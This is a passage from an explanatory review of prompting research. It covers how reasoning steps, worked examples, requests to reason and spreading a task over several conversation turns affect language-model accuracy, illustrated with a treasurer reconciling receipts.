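Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, removed written steps from a long prompt for an engineering task. Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had to write a program that calculates the forces at a beam's supports. The steps were to identify the beam's geometry, supports, loads and the quantity to calculate, and then to outline the order of the code before writing it. The prompt also assigned the model a role, listed blocks of code every program must contain, and included worked examples. They ran each version of the prompt 500 times on each of three problems.

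| Version of the prompt | Beam with upward loads | Beam with downward loads | Cantilever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Without the reasoning steps | 100% | 99.8% | 78.4% |
| Without the rules about code blocks | 93.6% | 97.0% | 55.6% |

Removing the steps hurt performance only on the cantilever, a beam fixed at one end and free at the other. The cantilever was also the only one of the three beam types that the prompt did not already cover, which suggests that the model could copy a familiar solution without the steps but needed them to adapt to a new case. The treasurer would therefore have a good reason to keep her procedure if next quarter's receipts include something her example doesn't show.

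However, deleting the steps probably understates how much they can help, because the prompt's one complete worked example still demonstrated the same reasoning before its code. Deleting that example instead reduced the score to zero on all three problems, because the programs had missing or disordered sections and failed to run. This does not show that the example would have been enough without the other parts.

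*PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts on the N-Queens puzzle, which asks for N queens on an N-by-N chessboard with none attacking another. One misplaced queen makes the whole answer wrong. Seven open models attempted boards from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12, in 2,800 trials. A structured prompt, designed to make the models reason about the constraints, raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 90.0%, but answers took 1.56 times as long. Because the study compared whole prompts, it cannot show how much each instruction contributed to the gain.

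Xu and colleagues also report a larger gain, from 26.8% to 93.8% across 86 algorithmic tasks, but with a trained system of three agents. One agent carries out the steps, another checks the constraints, and a coordinator decides when to go back. In their ablations, the repeated checking contributed most to the gain. The treasurer's fifth step is to have the chatbot confirm that all 40 receipts appear exactly once, but this check is much weaker because the same model does the work and checks it in one answer.

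### Whether stronger models gain less

Xu and colleagues found that the structured prompt raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 244.9% relative to its starting score, and a 120-billion-parameter model's by 66.8%. Relative gains exaggerate the difference. For example, a rise from 20% to 69% is a relative gain of 245% and a rise from 55% to 92% is one of 67%, but the gains are 49 and 37 percentage points. The maximum score of 100% also limits relative gains, so a model can gain 66.8% only if it starts at 60% or lower. Smaller models probably benefited more from the structured prompt, but by less than the percentages suggest.

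Background shows the opposite pattern in Çelebi and Penczynski's results, with larger models gaining more from it. The full codebook text added 33.9 and 31.4 points to GPT 5.4's scores on the two strategic tasks, compared with 17.7 and 15.8 points for GPT 5.4-nano. The larger Qwen model also gained more than the smaller one on both tasks. A model must be able to apply a long definition to benefit from it, and even a more capable model has to be told how a particular group of economists numbered their categories.

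The difference makes sense if the N-Queens prompt mostly supplied a method and the codebooks mostly supplied facts. A capable model can work out a method for a well-known puzzle, but not a fact that only the treasurer knows. On this reading, her five steps should become less useful as models improve, while her background should stay useful. The evidence that the steps become less useful is thin, because it comes from one puzzle and open models of at most 120 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues tested a single model, so their results cannot show a trend across models. In Philippov and colleagues' comparison, which combined background with other changes, the richer prompt raised scores by 2.4 points on Claude Opus 4.8, 1.0 on GPT-5.5 and 0.5 on the weaker GPT-5 Mini, with no sign that stronger models had stopped benefiting.

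### Prompt length and model judges

Adding a part also makes the prompt longer, and length alone might affect a model. Experiments can check for this with a placebo, which is irrelevant text of the same length as the added part. Çelebi and Penczynski tested a placebo alongside their expanded codebooks, and GPT 5.4's accuracy again did not change significantly. But both relevant and irrelevant additions affected the smaller models when the prompt had no worked examples. An ablation without a placebo may therefore partly measure the effect of length on a small model. Liu and colleagues deleted parts without replacing them, although a shorter prompt is unlikely to explain why programs lacked whole sections.

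Answer length is a separate problem when language models do the judging. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the exhortation made essays 17 words longer on average, grant abstracts 14 and incident reports 66, and the judges tended to choose longer texts. The effect was smallest for translation, where the source passage largely fixes the length. Length may therefore account for some of the 76.8%, but probably not all of it, because a separate model that rated specific qualities also scored the translations as more fluent and found more concrete action items in the reports. That model could have the same biases as the judges, since it is a language model too. Bias towards a judge's own model family is less of a concern here, because each comparison was between two outputs from the same model.

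The other experiments scored outputs against fixed answers, so their results don't depend on taste. Most of their tasks are short, however. A model that classifies one message per request never has to carry a mistake from one step to the next or keep count of 40 receipts, so these experiments measure how a definition affects a single judgement. The beam problems involve more steps, but running one cantilever problem 500 times gives a precise success rate for that problem without showing how much the rate would vary across others.

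## Experiments with worked examples and requests to reason

Worked examples and requests to reason both began as ways to get a model to do something it did not do by default, and both produced very large gains on some tasks with the models of 2020 to 2022. Developers then trained newer models to do much of this unprompted, so the two techniques help those models less.

### Gains on the early models

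Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, with no examples in the prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with many. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, although a single example lowered it to 72.5%. Part of the LAMBADA gain probably came from the format of the examples, because, as Brown and colleagues pointed out, fill-in-the-blank examples let the model infer that the answer was exactly one word.

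Examples that gave only the answer helped much less on problems that take several calculations. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained the tennis-ball example with only its answer, the model's answer was 27. With the working added to the example, the model correctly calculated that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

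In the spring of 2022, Kojima and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model descended from GPT-3. They used two sets of school maths problems, MultiArith and the harder GSM8K, which many later studies also use. The table shows what each prompt would add to the apples question.

| Prompt | What it adds to the question | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A cue for the answer, such as "The answer is" | 17.7% | 10.4% |
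| Few-shot | Eight solved problems with only their answers, such as "The answer is 11." | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Zero-shot with a request to reason | "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Few-shot with reasoning | The same eight problems with their working, such as "5 + 6 = 11." | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Plain examples raised the scores by 16 and 5 points, and using eight of them worked no better than using two. The request to reason raised the scores by 61 and 30 points. Worked examples raised the scores most, but adding the request to them changed the scores by only −0.2 and +2.8 points, because both techniques get the model to write out its working.

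The gains over the first row might be larger than those in ordinary use. A cue such as "The answer is" makes the model answer immediately, so the experiment compares reasoning with no reasoning. Someone who typed in the apples question without that cue might have received some working.

On GSM8K, only large models benefited from examples that included working. Wei and colleagues' examples raised the score of PaLM, a Google model, from 17.9% to 56.9% at its full size of 540 billion parameters. At 8 billion parameters, the score fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and Wei and colleagues noticed that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Easy problems left little room for improvement. On problems that need a single calculation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without working in the examples. Including working lowered GPT-3's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge,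 from 79.5% to 73.5%.

### Why writing out the working helped

Worked examples are longer than plain ones, may steer the model towards relevant knowledge, and get it to write intermediate results. Wei and colleagues varied the examples they gave LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, to find out which of these differences mattered. LaMDA scored 6.5% on GSM8K after plain examples and 14.3% after worked examples.

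LaMDA scored only 6.4% when it produced extra tokens as a row of dots in place of the working, and 6.1% when the working came after the answer. Writing only an equation before the answer did not help either (5.4%), although on an easier set of problems equations did nearly as well as full working (35.1% against 36.7%). In one GSM8K problem, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA answered 6 when it wrote only the equation 4 + 20 × 0.25, but when it wrote out the working, it found 5 points for the second period and 9 in total.

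This fits the theorems on intermediate steps, in which a model gains from writing down results and reading them back. Dots contain no results to read back, and working written after the answer cannot change it.

An explanation placed after the answer can still help by showing why the example's answer is right. Lampinen and colleagues (2022) tested explanations of this kind on a varied set of hard tasks and found that they helped large models but not small ones. This is consistent with LaMDA's result if understanding the question was harder in those tasks than calculating the answer. In the treasurer's example, the note "possible swapped digits" is a short explanation of this kind, placed after the statement that the amounts differ by £18.00.

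The wording of a request to reason mattered a good deal. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith. The model scored 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 57.5% with "Let's think", and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", which is close to its score with no added sentence. Three irrelevant remarks served as controls. The model scored 13.1% with one of them, "It's a beautiful day", so extra words alone did not produce the gain.

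### What a model takes from worked examples

An example shows what the inputs look like, which answers are possible, how to format an answer, and which answer goes with which input. Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether the pairing of inputs and answers matters by giving the examples random labels. Accuracy fell only slightly on many classification tasks, which suggested that models relied more on the form of the examples than on whether their labels were correct.

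Kojima and colleagues took one of their experiments as evidence that answer format matters, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. They placed worked examples from CommonsenseQA before maths problems. On AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, these unrelated examples raised the score from 22.4% to 31.9%, while matching examples raised it to 39.0%. On MultiArith, where the answers are plain numbers, the unrelated examples raised the score from 17.7% to 27.0%, while matching examples raised it to 88.2%. The unrelated examples therefore achieved more than half of the matching examples' gain on AQUA-RAT, where they shared the answer format, and about an eighth on MultiArith, where they didn't. But in percentage points the two gains from unrelated examples were almost identical, at 9.5 and 9.3. The fractions differ because matching examples added much more on MultiArith.

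Min and colleagues' result also depends on the task being familiar. A model trained on many film reviews can label praise as "positive" without correctly labelled examples. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) describes a harsher test, in which the examples consistently reversed the usual labels. Large models tended to follow the reversed labels, while small ones tended to keep the usual meanings. Large models can therefore learn from how examples pair inputs with answers, at least when the pairing follows a consistent rule. The details of the treasurer's example will probably matter, since only she can say how her club records a discrepancy. If the example wrongly listed a two-day delay as a discrepancy, a capable model might well copy the mistake throughout the report.

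The order of examples can matter as much as their content. Lu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in detail. Wei and colleagues cite an extreme case from 2021 in which reordering the same examples moved GPT-3's accuracy on film-review sentiment from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. A likely reason is that several examples in a row with the same label push the model towards that label. Order had far less effect with arithmetic examples that included working. Across five random orders, LaMDA's scores on GSM8K had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. The exception was tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, a task where every answer is one of two labels, as in the film-review task.

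The example writer's skill also matters. Three of the paper's co-authors independently wrote out the reasoning for the same examples. On the coin task, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's version and 71.4% with another's. Two of them could not write reasoning that got a model to reverse a five-item list, but the model did so perfectly with the third's version.

### Which tasks benefit from a request to reason

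By 2024, researchers were using chain-of-thought prompting on many kinds of tasks, including many that take only one step. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, in 1,218 experiments. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.1% with direct answering and 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting.

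Researchers might have published mainly the cases where the technique worked, so Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On knowledge, commonsense and informal reasoning, asking the model to reason gave a statistically significant gain in only 59 of 182 combinations of model and dataset. Of those 59 gains, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two broad collections of exam questions.

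Even on MMLU, most of the benefit came from maths. As much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. This is a rough way to identify maths questions because it depends partly on what the model wrote, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such an uneven split.

Sprague and colleagues then tested how much of the gain from reasoning comes from planning and how much from execution. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people at an event, which overstates the true number by 20%. Planning means turning this into an equation, in which 1.2 times the true number is 48. Execution means solving it to get 40. They had models write a plan as a short program or a set of logical statements, and then either answer immediately, work through the plan in text, or pass it to software that could solve it. On many datasets, most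 of the gain came from working through the plan, and little came from having one. Passing the plan to software did better still in most cases.

That result is useful for the treasurer because her third step, finding one payment that equals the sum of several receipts, involves a lot of arithmetic. A model would do badly at it if it answered immediately, better if it wrote out its sums, and probably best if it could run a small program.

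In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), one of the Prompting Science Reports, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested the same request on newer models. According to a summary in Wharton's *Research and Insights*, models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20 to 80% longer. Greater variability matters to anyone who runs a prompt only once, because they may still get a bad answer even when the average is higher.

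Other reports from the same group tested popular prompt additions that do not ask for reasoning. Threatening the model or offering it a tip did not significantly improve its results on hard benchmarks, and telling it to act as a world-class expert did not reliably improve its accuracy.

Asking for reasoning can still raise or lower a model's score substantially in 2026. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on written descriptions of household rooms. Some questions required a model to work out directions as someone standing or facing elsewhere would see them. On these questions, asking for reasoning instead of using a direct prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 32 points and lowered that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by 16. The researchers left models' built-in long reasoning to future work, so these results don't show what a request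 to reason would add for a reasoning model.

### Models that reason without a request

Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 reasoned by default when given a reasoning problem. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts from a row of blank positions and can fill them in any order, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. The researchers gave LLaDA-8B GSM8K problems with three instructions. The first asked for the answer and ruled out any reasoning. The second specified only how the response should end. The third specified the same ending and added "Let's think step by step".

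| Instruction | Responses with reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0% | 45.7% |
| Answer format only | 96.4% | 77.7% |
| Format and request to reason | 100% | 72.9% |

The percentages with reasoning come from the first 250 problems, and the accuracies from 247 of them. The first two rows suggest that reasoning still raised accuracy by 32 points. But the model reasoned in nearly every case once the prompt allowed it to, so asking it to reason could make almost no difference. In this sense, people are right to say that chain-of-thought prompting has lost its value.

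On the other 1,069 problems in the test set, the request lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%. Yeom and colleagues found that in 24.5% of responses with the request, and 15.9% without it, the model settled on its final answer before filling in most of the reasoning that appears ahead of that answer. When they made the model fill its blanks roughly from left to right, accuracy was 82.5% without the request and 83.2% with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An ordinary model always writes from left to right, so the request should not lower its accuracy in this way.

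How much a request to reason helps also depends on the rest of the prompt, and two recent studies found very different gains for the same models. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models GSM8K problems either alone or with "Let's think step by step". The added sentence raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 67.3% to 81.4%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 88.6% to 90.9%. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) mainly studied how emotional wording affects maths, but they also tested the original problems with and without a request to reason. Their basic prompt told the model to answer the problem and write the final number after a marker. Adding the request raised Llama's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.0% and Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.8%.

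So the request to reason raised Llama's score by 14 points and Qwen's by 2 in one study, but Llama's by 2 and Qwen's by 13 in the other. Dokme and colleagues used only 400 of the problems, but sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. With the request, each model's two scores are within about five points of each other. The studies differ mostly in the scores without the request, presumably because slight differences in the basic prompt affected how often each model tried to answer immediately. For small models like these, adding a request to reason seems to be an easy way to reduce that risk.

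The strongest models don't have this weakness on these problems. The six frontier models that Dokme and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4 and the reasoning model o3, averaged 96.5% without the request to reason and 96.4% with it. Scores this close to the maximum leave it unclear whether the request would matter on harder problems.

### The guidance–distraction trade-off

The benefit of worked examples has fallen even more than the benefit of asking the model to reason step by step. In 2022, worked examples scored 8 points higher than the request on GSM8K with text-davinci-002. In Dokme and colleagues' results for twelve open models, eight worked examples gave an average of 74.9%, asking the model to solve the problem step by step gave 80.9%, and a basic prompt with neither gave 78.6%.

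Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples guide a model towards writing out its reasoning, but they also prompt it to imitate someone else's style and layout, and may pull it towards the content of unrelated problems. The guidance outweighs the distraction if the model would not otherwise reason, but adds nothing if the model already reasons well, so only the distraction remains.

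The experiments tested the idea on three models from 2024. Mathstral-7B specialises in multi-step maths, Qwen2.5-7B is a general model with strong maths results, and Llama-3.1-8B is a general model without an emphasis on maths. None is a reasoning model like o1. The examples came either from GSM8K's training problems, with human-written solutions, or from correct solutions that the same model had produced earlier when asked to reason. The last two columns give the best result from prompts with 1 to 16 examples.

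| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With human-written examples | With the model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points but raised Llama's by 13. For Qwen, the loss is smaller than Pushkin and colleagues suggest. In the text, they give 83.4% as its best score with human-written examples, but their results table includes 87.6%, only a point below its score with the problem alone.

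One of the published problems asks how much water is in a mixture of two drinks. Someone pours 10 litres of an orange drink that is two-thirds water into 15 litres of a pineapple drink that is three-fifths water, but spills a litre of the orange drink on the way. Mathstral calculated that the remaining 9 litres of orange drink contain 6 litres of water, added the 9 litres of water in the pineapple drink, and answered 15. Llama began with "16 liters", then calculated the correct total of 15, but continued and returned to 16. A worked example, or a request to show working, makes Llama less likely to give an answer before calculating.

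The comparison between human-written and self-written examples is the best evidence for distraction. Mathstral scored about 11 points higher with its own solutions, even though both sets were correct. But the human solutions may be shorter or skip steps that Mathstral would normally write out, so a model that copies them would do less intermediate calculation. In that case, the examples would do harm by leading the model to work through problems less well rather than by distracting it, and the remedy would be more detailed examples instead of fewer.

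Dokme and colleagues' results also complicate the claim that examples become more harmful as models improve. The smallest of their twelve models, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 34.0% when asked to reason and 19.5% with examples, a loss of 14.5 points. The two largest, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points each, or about five problems out of 400. Strong models have little room to add errors, but if the claim is right, very small models should suffer least from examples because they need the most guidance. Imitating a layout while calculating may be especially hard for them. The prompts with examples also left out the instruction to solve the problem step by step, so the examples were not the only change.

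Examples also do not lower scores on every test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the twelve models averaged about 85% both with examples and with a request to reason, and Mistral-7B scored 11 points higher with examples. Pushkin and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and only on GSM8K. The evidence supports only the conclusion that generic maths examples no longer help most current models with school maths and often lower their scores. Such examples are therefore a poor default for measuring ability, though developers still used them for this in the official reports on Mathstral and Qwen2.5. They can also make a new method look more effective than it is, because researchers are comparing it with a weak baseline.

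### Unusual formats and private conventions

A maths example gives a modern model almost no new information. Examples should help more when they contain something the model could not have learned in training, such as an unfamiliar answer format.

In tests by Pushkin and colleagues, worked examples taught Qwen only where to put its answer. GSM8K's solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, and one way of scoring the models was to search for that pattern. After one example, 96.5% of Qwen's answers did not follow the pattern, and the model scored 3.0%. With 16 examples, only 4.6% did not follow it, and the score rose to 81.1%. When the researchers instead asked Qwen to state its final number separately, the same solutions scored 86.9% after one example and 84.5% after 16.

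Adding a written description of the answer format greatly reduced the number of examples needed, and a single example was then enough to bring the failures down to 0.7%. If the treasurer can describe the layout in a sentence, she should write that sentence and use her example to confirm it.

Examples can specify formats that are hard to describe in a sentence. In the experiment by Alfageeh and colleagues, examples taught models to turn programming requests into a special logical notation. In one prompt they print, the example was enough to specify the task. Their deletion procedure could remove the model's role, the task description and the closing rules without changing the output, as long as it kept a skeleton of the example with its labels and formulas. The two largest models needed the least text, producing the same output after the procedure deleted around 80 to 86% of the characters,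 compared with about half for Llama-3.1-8B.

Private conventions are the other case where examples still matter. Çelebi and Penczynski's labelled messages helped GPT 5.4 greatly when the prompt otherwise explained the economists' numbering in only one line, but hardly at all when it contained the full codebook. Examples and written definitions can replace each other, so a user can choose whichever is easier to produce. The treasurer may struggle to write down every rule her club follows, but she can copy entries from last quarter's report.

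She should choose entries that differ. On the Bayesian account, a second case of swapped digits would add little information, while an entry for a receipt with no payment, or for one transfer that covers several receipts, would show how to handle a case that her first example doesn't cover.

A request to reason can conflict with a strict format. In another part of the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, models had to describe a room in JSON, a structured format that software can read, and asking for reasoning disrupted the output of most of the open models. If the treasurer wants a table she can load into a spreadsheet, she should ask the model to keep any working separate from the table.

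## Experiments that reveal the task over several turns

Nearly every experiment described so far gave the model its whole prompt at once. Testing whether timing itself matters requires keeping the information the same and changing only when the model receives it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. In 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task they report, the model scored lower when it received the requirements one at a time.

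### Cutting an instruction into shards

Laban and colleagues split instructions into "shards" that each carry one piece of information. One of their examples is a school maths problem that asks how long Jay needs to reach 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard always states the overall goal, and the others must make sense in any order. A language model proposed the shards, and the researchers then checked and edited them by hand.

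| Turn | What the user reveals | Answer the information supports so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jay wants to be ready for a snowball fight; how long will it take? | None |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | None |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | None |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 3 hours |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that responds after the fourth message will probably answer three hours, and it has to change that answer when the fifth message arrives.

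Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It could see all the shards, chose which one to reveal next, and reworded it to fit the conversation. The model under test had no warning that more details would follow. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. This rule favours turn-by-turn delivery, because the model may get several attempts at a task instead of the single attempt it gets with a complete prompt.

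The researchers compared five ways of delivering the same information:

- FULL: the original instruction in one message.
- CONCAT: all the shards as a bulleted list in one message.
- SHARDED: at most one new shard per message.
- RECAP: a SHARDED conversation, followed by a last message that repeats every shard.
- SNOWBALL: each message repeats all the earlier shards and adds a new one.

Splitting an instruction into shards also rewords it, so a model might do worse on SHARDED because a shard was clumsily worded or had lost a detail. CONCAT controls for this by giving the model the same shards in a single message. If a model does well on FULL and CONCAT but badly on SHARDED, the wording of the shards can't be the main cause.

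### The size of the loss

The main experiment covered 600 instructions, with ten runs for each model and each of the first three conditions. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, had these average scores out of 100:

| Task | What the model has to produce | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | A query that retrieves the requested data | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
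| Actions | Function calls, which are commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths | The answer to a word problem | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so rewording explains little of the loss. That figure is slightly too high because the researchers had discarded instructions on which CONCAT scored below 80% of FULL in trial runs. But the filter didn't affect the much larger gap between CONCAT and SHARDED.

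The 39% average drop reported in the abstract is relative, meaning that a model's SHARDED score was on average 61% of its FULL score on the same task. In absolute terms, the scores in the main results table average about 67 for FULL and 40 for SHARDED, a loss of 27 points. The paper's opening figure gives 35%, but its caption doesn't define that number and the results table doesn't reproduce it. The 39% figure is the better one to use, and *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) cites the 2026 conference version for it.

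When the task was revealed over several turns, models that did well on complete prompts lost nearly as large a share of their performance as weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its FULL performance, and the far weaker Llama-3.1-8B kept 62.5%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64.1% and 60.8%.

It is unnatural to describe a task in five or more messages with one fact in each, so Laban and colleagues also split 31 instructions into between two and eight shards. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even with two shards. The treasurer may have the same problem if she sends an otherwise complete prompt and mentions the sports hall in a second message.

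### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can fall because a model has stopped being able to solve some problems, or because it now solves them only some of the time. To separate these, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction N times, giving scores S₁ to S_N, and calculated three quantities:

average performance = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

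Suppose two models both average 60 on ten problems. One solves only the same six problems in every run, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The other solves each problem in six of ten runs, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. Trying again would help only with the second model.

From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst SHARDED runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart on average. The models could often still reach a good answer, but they did so much less reliably.

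The fall in aptitude is small partly because of how aptitude is measured. On four of the six tasks, each run scores either 0 or 100, and two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100. A model could therefore drop from ten successes to two with no loss of aptitude.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, didn't make GPT-4o reliable in SHARDED conversations. At temperature 0, its unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on complete prompts but stayed at around 30 in SHARDED conversations, even when the simulated user also ran at temperature 0. A one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

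### Early answers and repeated requirements

In the code and maths tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first attempted one in the last fifth. Waiting may not have caused the better scores, since models may wait more often on easier problems. But the result fits the snowball example, where an early answer needs an assumption that a later message contradicts.

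The answers also grew over a SHARDED conversation, ending up 20 to 300% longer than answers to complete prompts, depending on the task. Even correct programs were 27% longer, which suggests that the models were patching their first drafts when they should have started again.

Repeating the requirements should fix the problem if the only cause is that they are scattered across turns. Laban and colleagues tested this with RECAP and SNOWBALL on the code, database, actions and maths tasks.

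| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| CONCAT | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| SHARDED | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| RECAP | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| SNOWBALL | 61.8 | 65.3 |

RECAP recovered 44% of the gap between SHARDED and FULL for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. SNOWBALL recovered 31% and 18%, respectively, although the paper's text gives a range of 15–20%. SNOWBALL is the more realistic remedy because RECAP depends on identifying the last message, which can't be predicted in a real chat.

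The last message in RECAP contains everything a CONCAT prompt does, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with RECAP. The main difference is the conversation that came before. If the treasurer's chat has gone wrong, she will probably do better putting all her requirements into a new chat than restating them in the old one. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the chatbot to consolidate everything it has been told, then taking the result to a new chat. The CONCAT scores support this only indirectly, because the researchers had checked the lists in those prompts. A chatbot's own summary might include an assumption from the failed attempt, so she should read it before pasting it.

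### Newer models and their own earlier replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison between FULL and SHARDED with five models on the same six tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average losses were:

| Model | Loss from FULL to SHARDED |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .137 |
| Grok 4.5 | .164 |
| GPT-4o | .193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | .211 |
| Qwen3-14B | .224 |

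These are absolute losses, equivalent to 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, so they can't be compared with the 39%. GPT-4o lost 19 points in this study and 28 in the 2025 experiment, so changes in the set-up alone can move the result by about nine points. Comparing models within the newer study is safer. GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o, and Grok 4.5 about 15% less, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, which are also newer than GPT-4o, lost more. Some newer models have therefore improved, but all five models still do clearly worse when the task is revealed over several turns.

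Li and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, limited every reply to 1,000 tokens and scored only the final reply. The token limit could cut off answers that would have been correct, especially from models that reason at length; the 2025 experiment allowed reasoning models 10,000 tokens. If answers grow over a conversation, a low limit would affect SHARDED more than FULL. Scoring only the final reply gives no credit to a model that reached the right answer and then changed it.

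Their main experiment tested how much of the loss comes from the model's own earlier replies. They took finished SHARDED conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. The average score rose from .550 to .577, which recovered only about a seventh of the average loss.

The average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Scores rose by .223 on function calls, with gains for all five models, but fell by .133 on code. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. An early draft of a program is probably worth keeping, whereas an early function call with guessed details may lead the model to repeat the guess. DeepSeek V3.2 scored .149 lower overall without its earlier replies.

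In a subset of 264 conversations, a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by .069, and repeating the word to match the original reply's length raised them by .068, so the effect didn't come from making the conversation shorter.

Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had produced worse results than the complete prompt, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most individual replacements changed nothing. Some of the improvements must be luck, because each conversation had about six chances to improve, and when the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs. As a control, Qwen3-14B continued 40 of its conversations again with no edit, and the edited versions still did better by an average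 of .085. Particular replies can therefore do harm, but nobody yet has a tested way to identify them during a conversation.

RECAP gathers the requirements but leaves the old drafts in place, while replacing the replies removes just the drafts. Each recovers only part of the lost performance, so the scattered requirements and the old drafts probably both contribute, though the two studies scored their conversations differently.

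### Training a model to wait

A model that answers well from one message and badly from several already has the ability it needs. Chen and colleagues tried to get five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to use that ability in conversation by training them on maths problems. In the first stage, each model learned from conversations in which the assistant waits to answer, or asks for a missing detail, until it has all the information. In the second, the researchers gave the model the same problem as a CONCAT prompt and as a conversation, then trained it to bring its token probabilities for the final answer in the conversation closer to those from the CONCAT prompt.

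The training closed 75 to 100% of the gap between SHARDED and CONCAT on maths. Llama-3.1-8B's SHARDED score rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, compared with a CONCAT score of 71.5% before training. The first stage, which taught the models to wait, raised the SHARDED score only to 55.6%, about two-fifths of the way to the CONCAT score. After that stage, the models tended to wait too long.

With a little more training, the same models recovered most of their losses on database queries and function calls. Some of that gain came from learning the required answer format. After training, for example, Phi-4 scored 89.0% on function-call tasks delivered turn by turn, compared with 67.3% with CONCAT before training.

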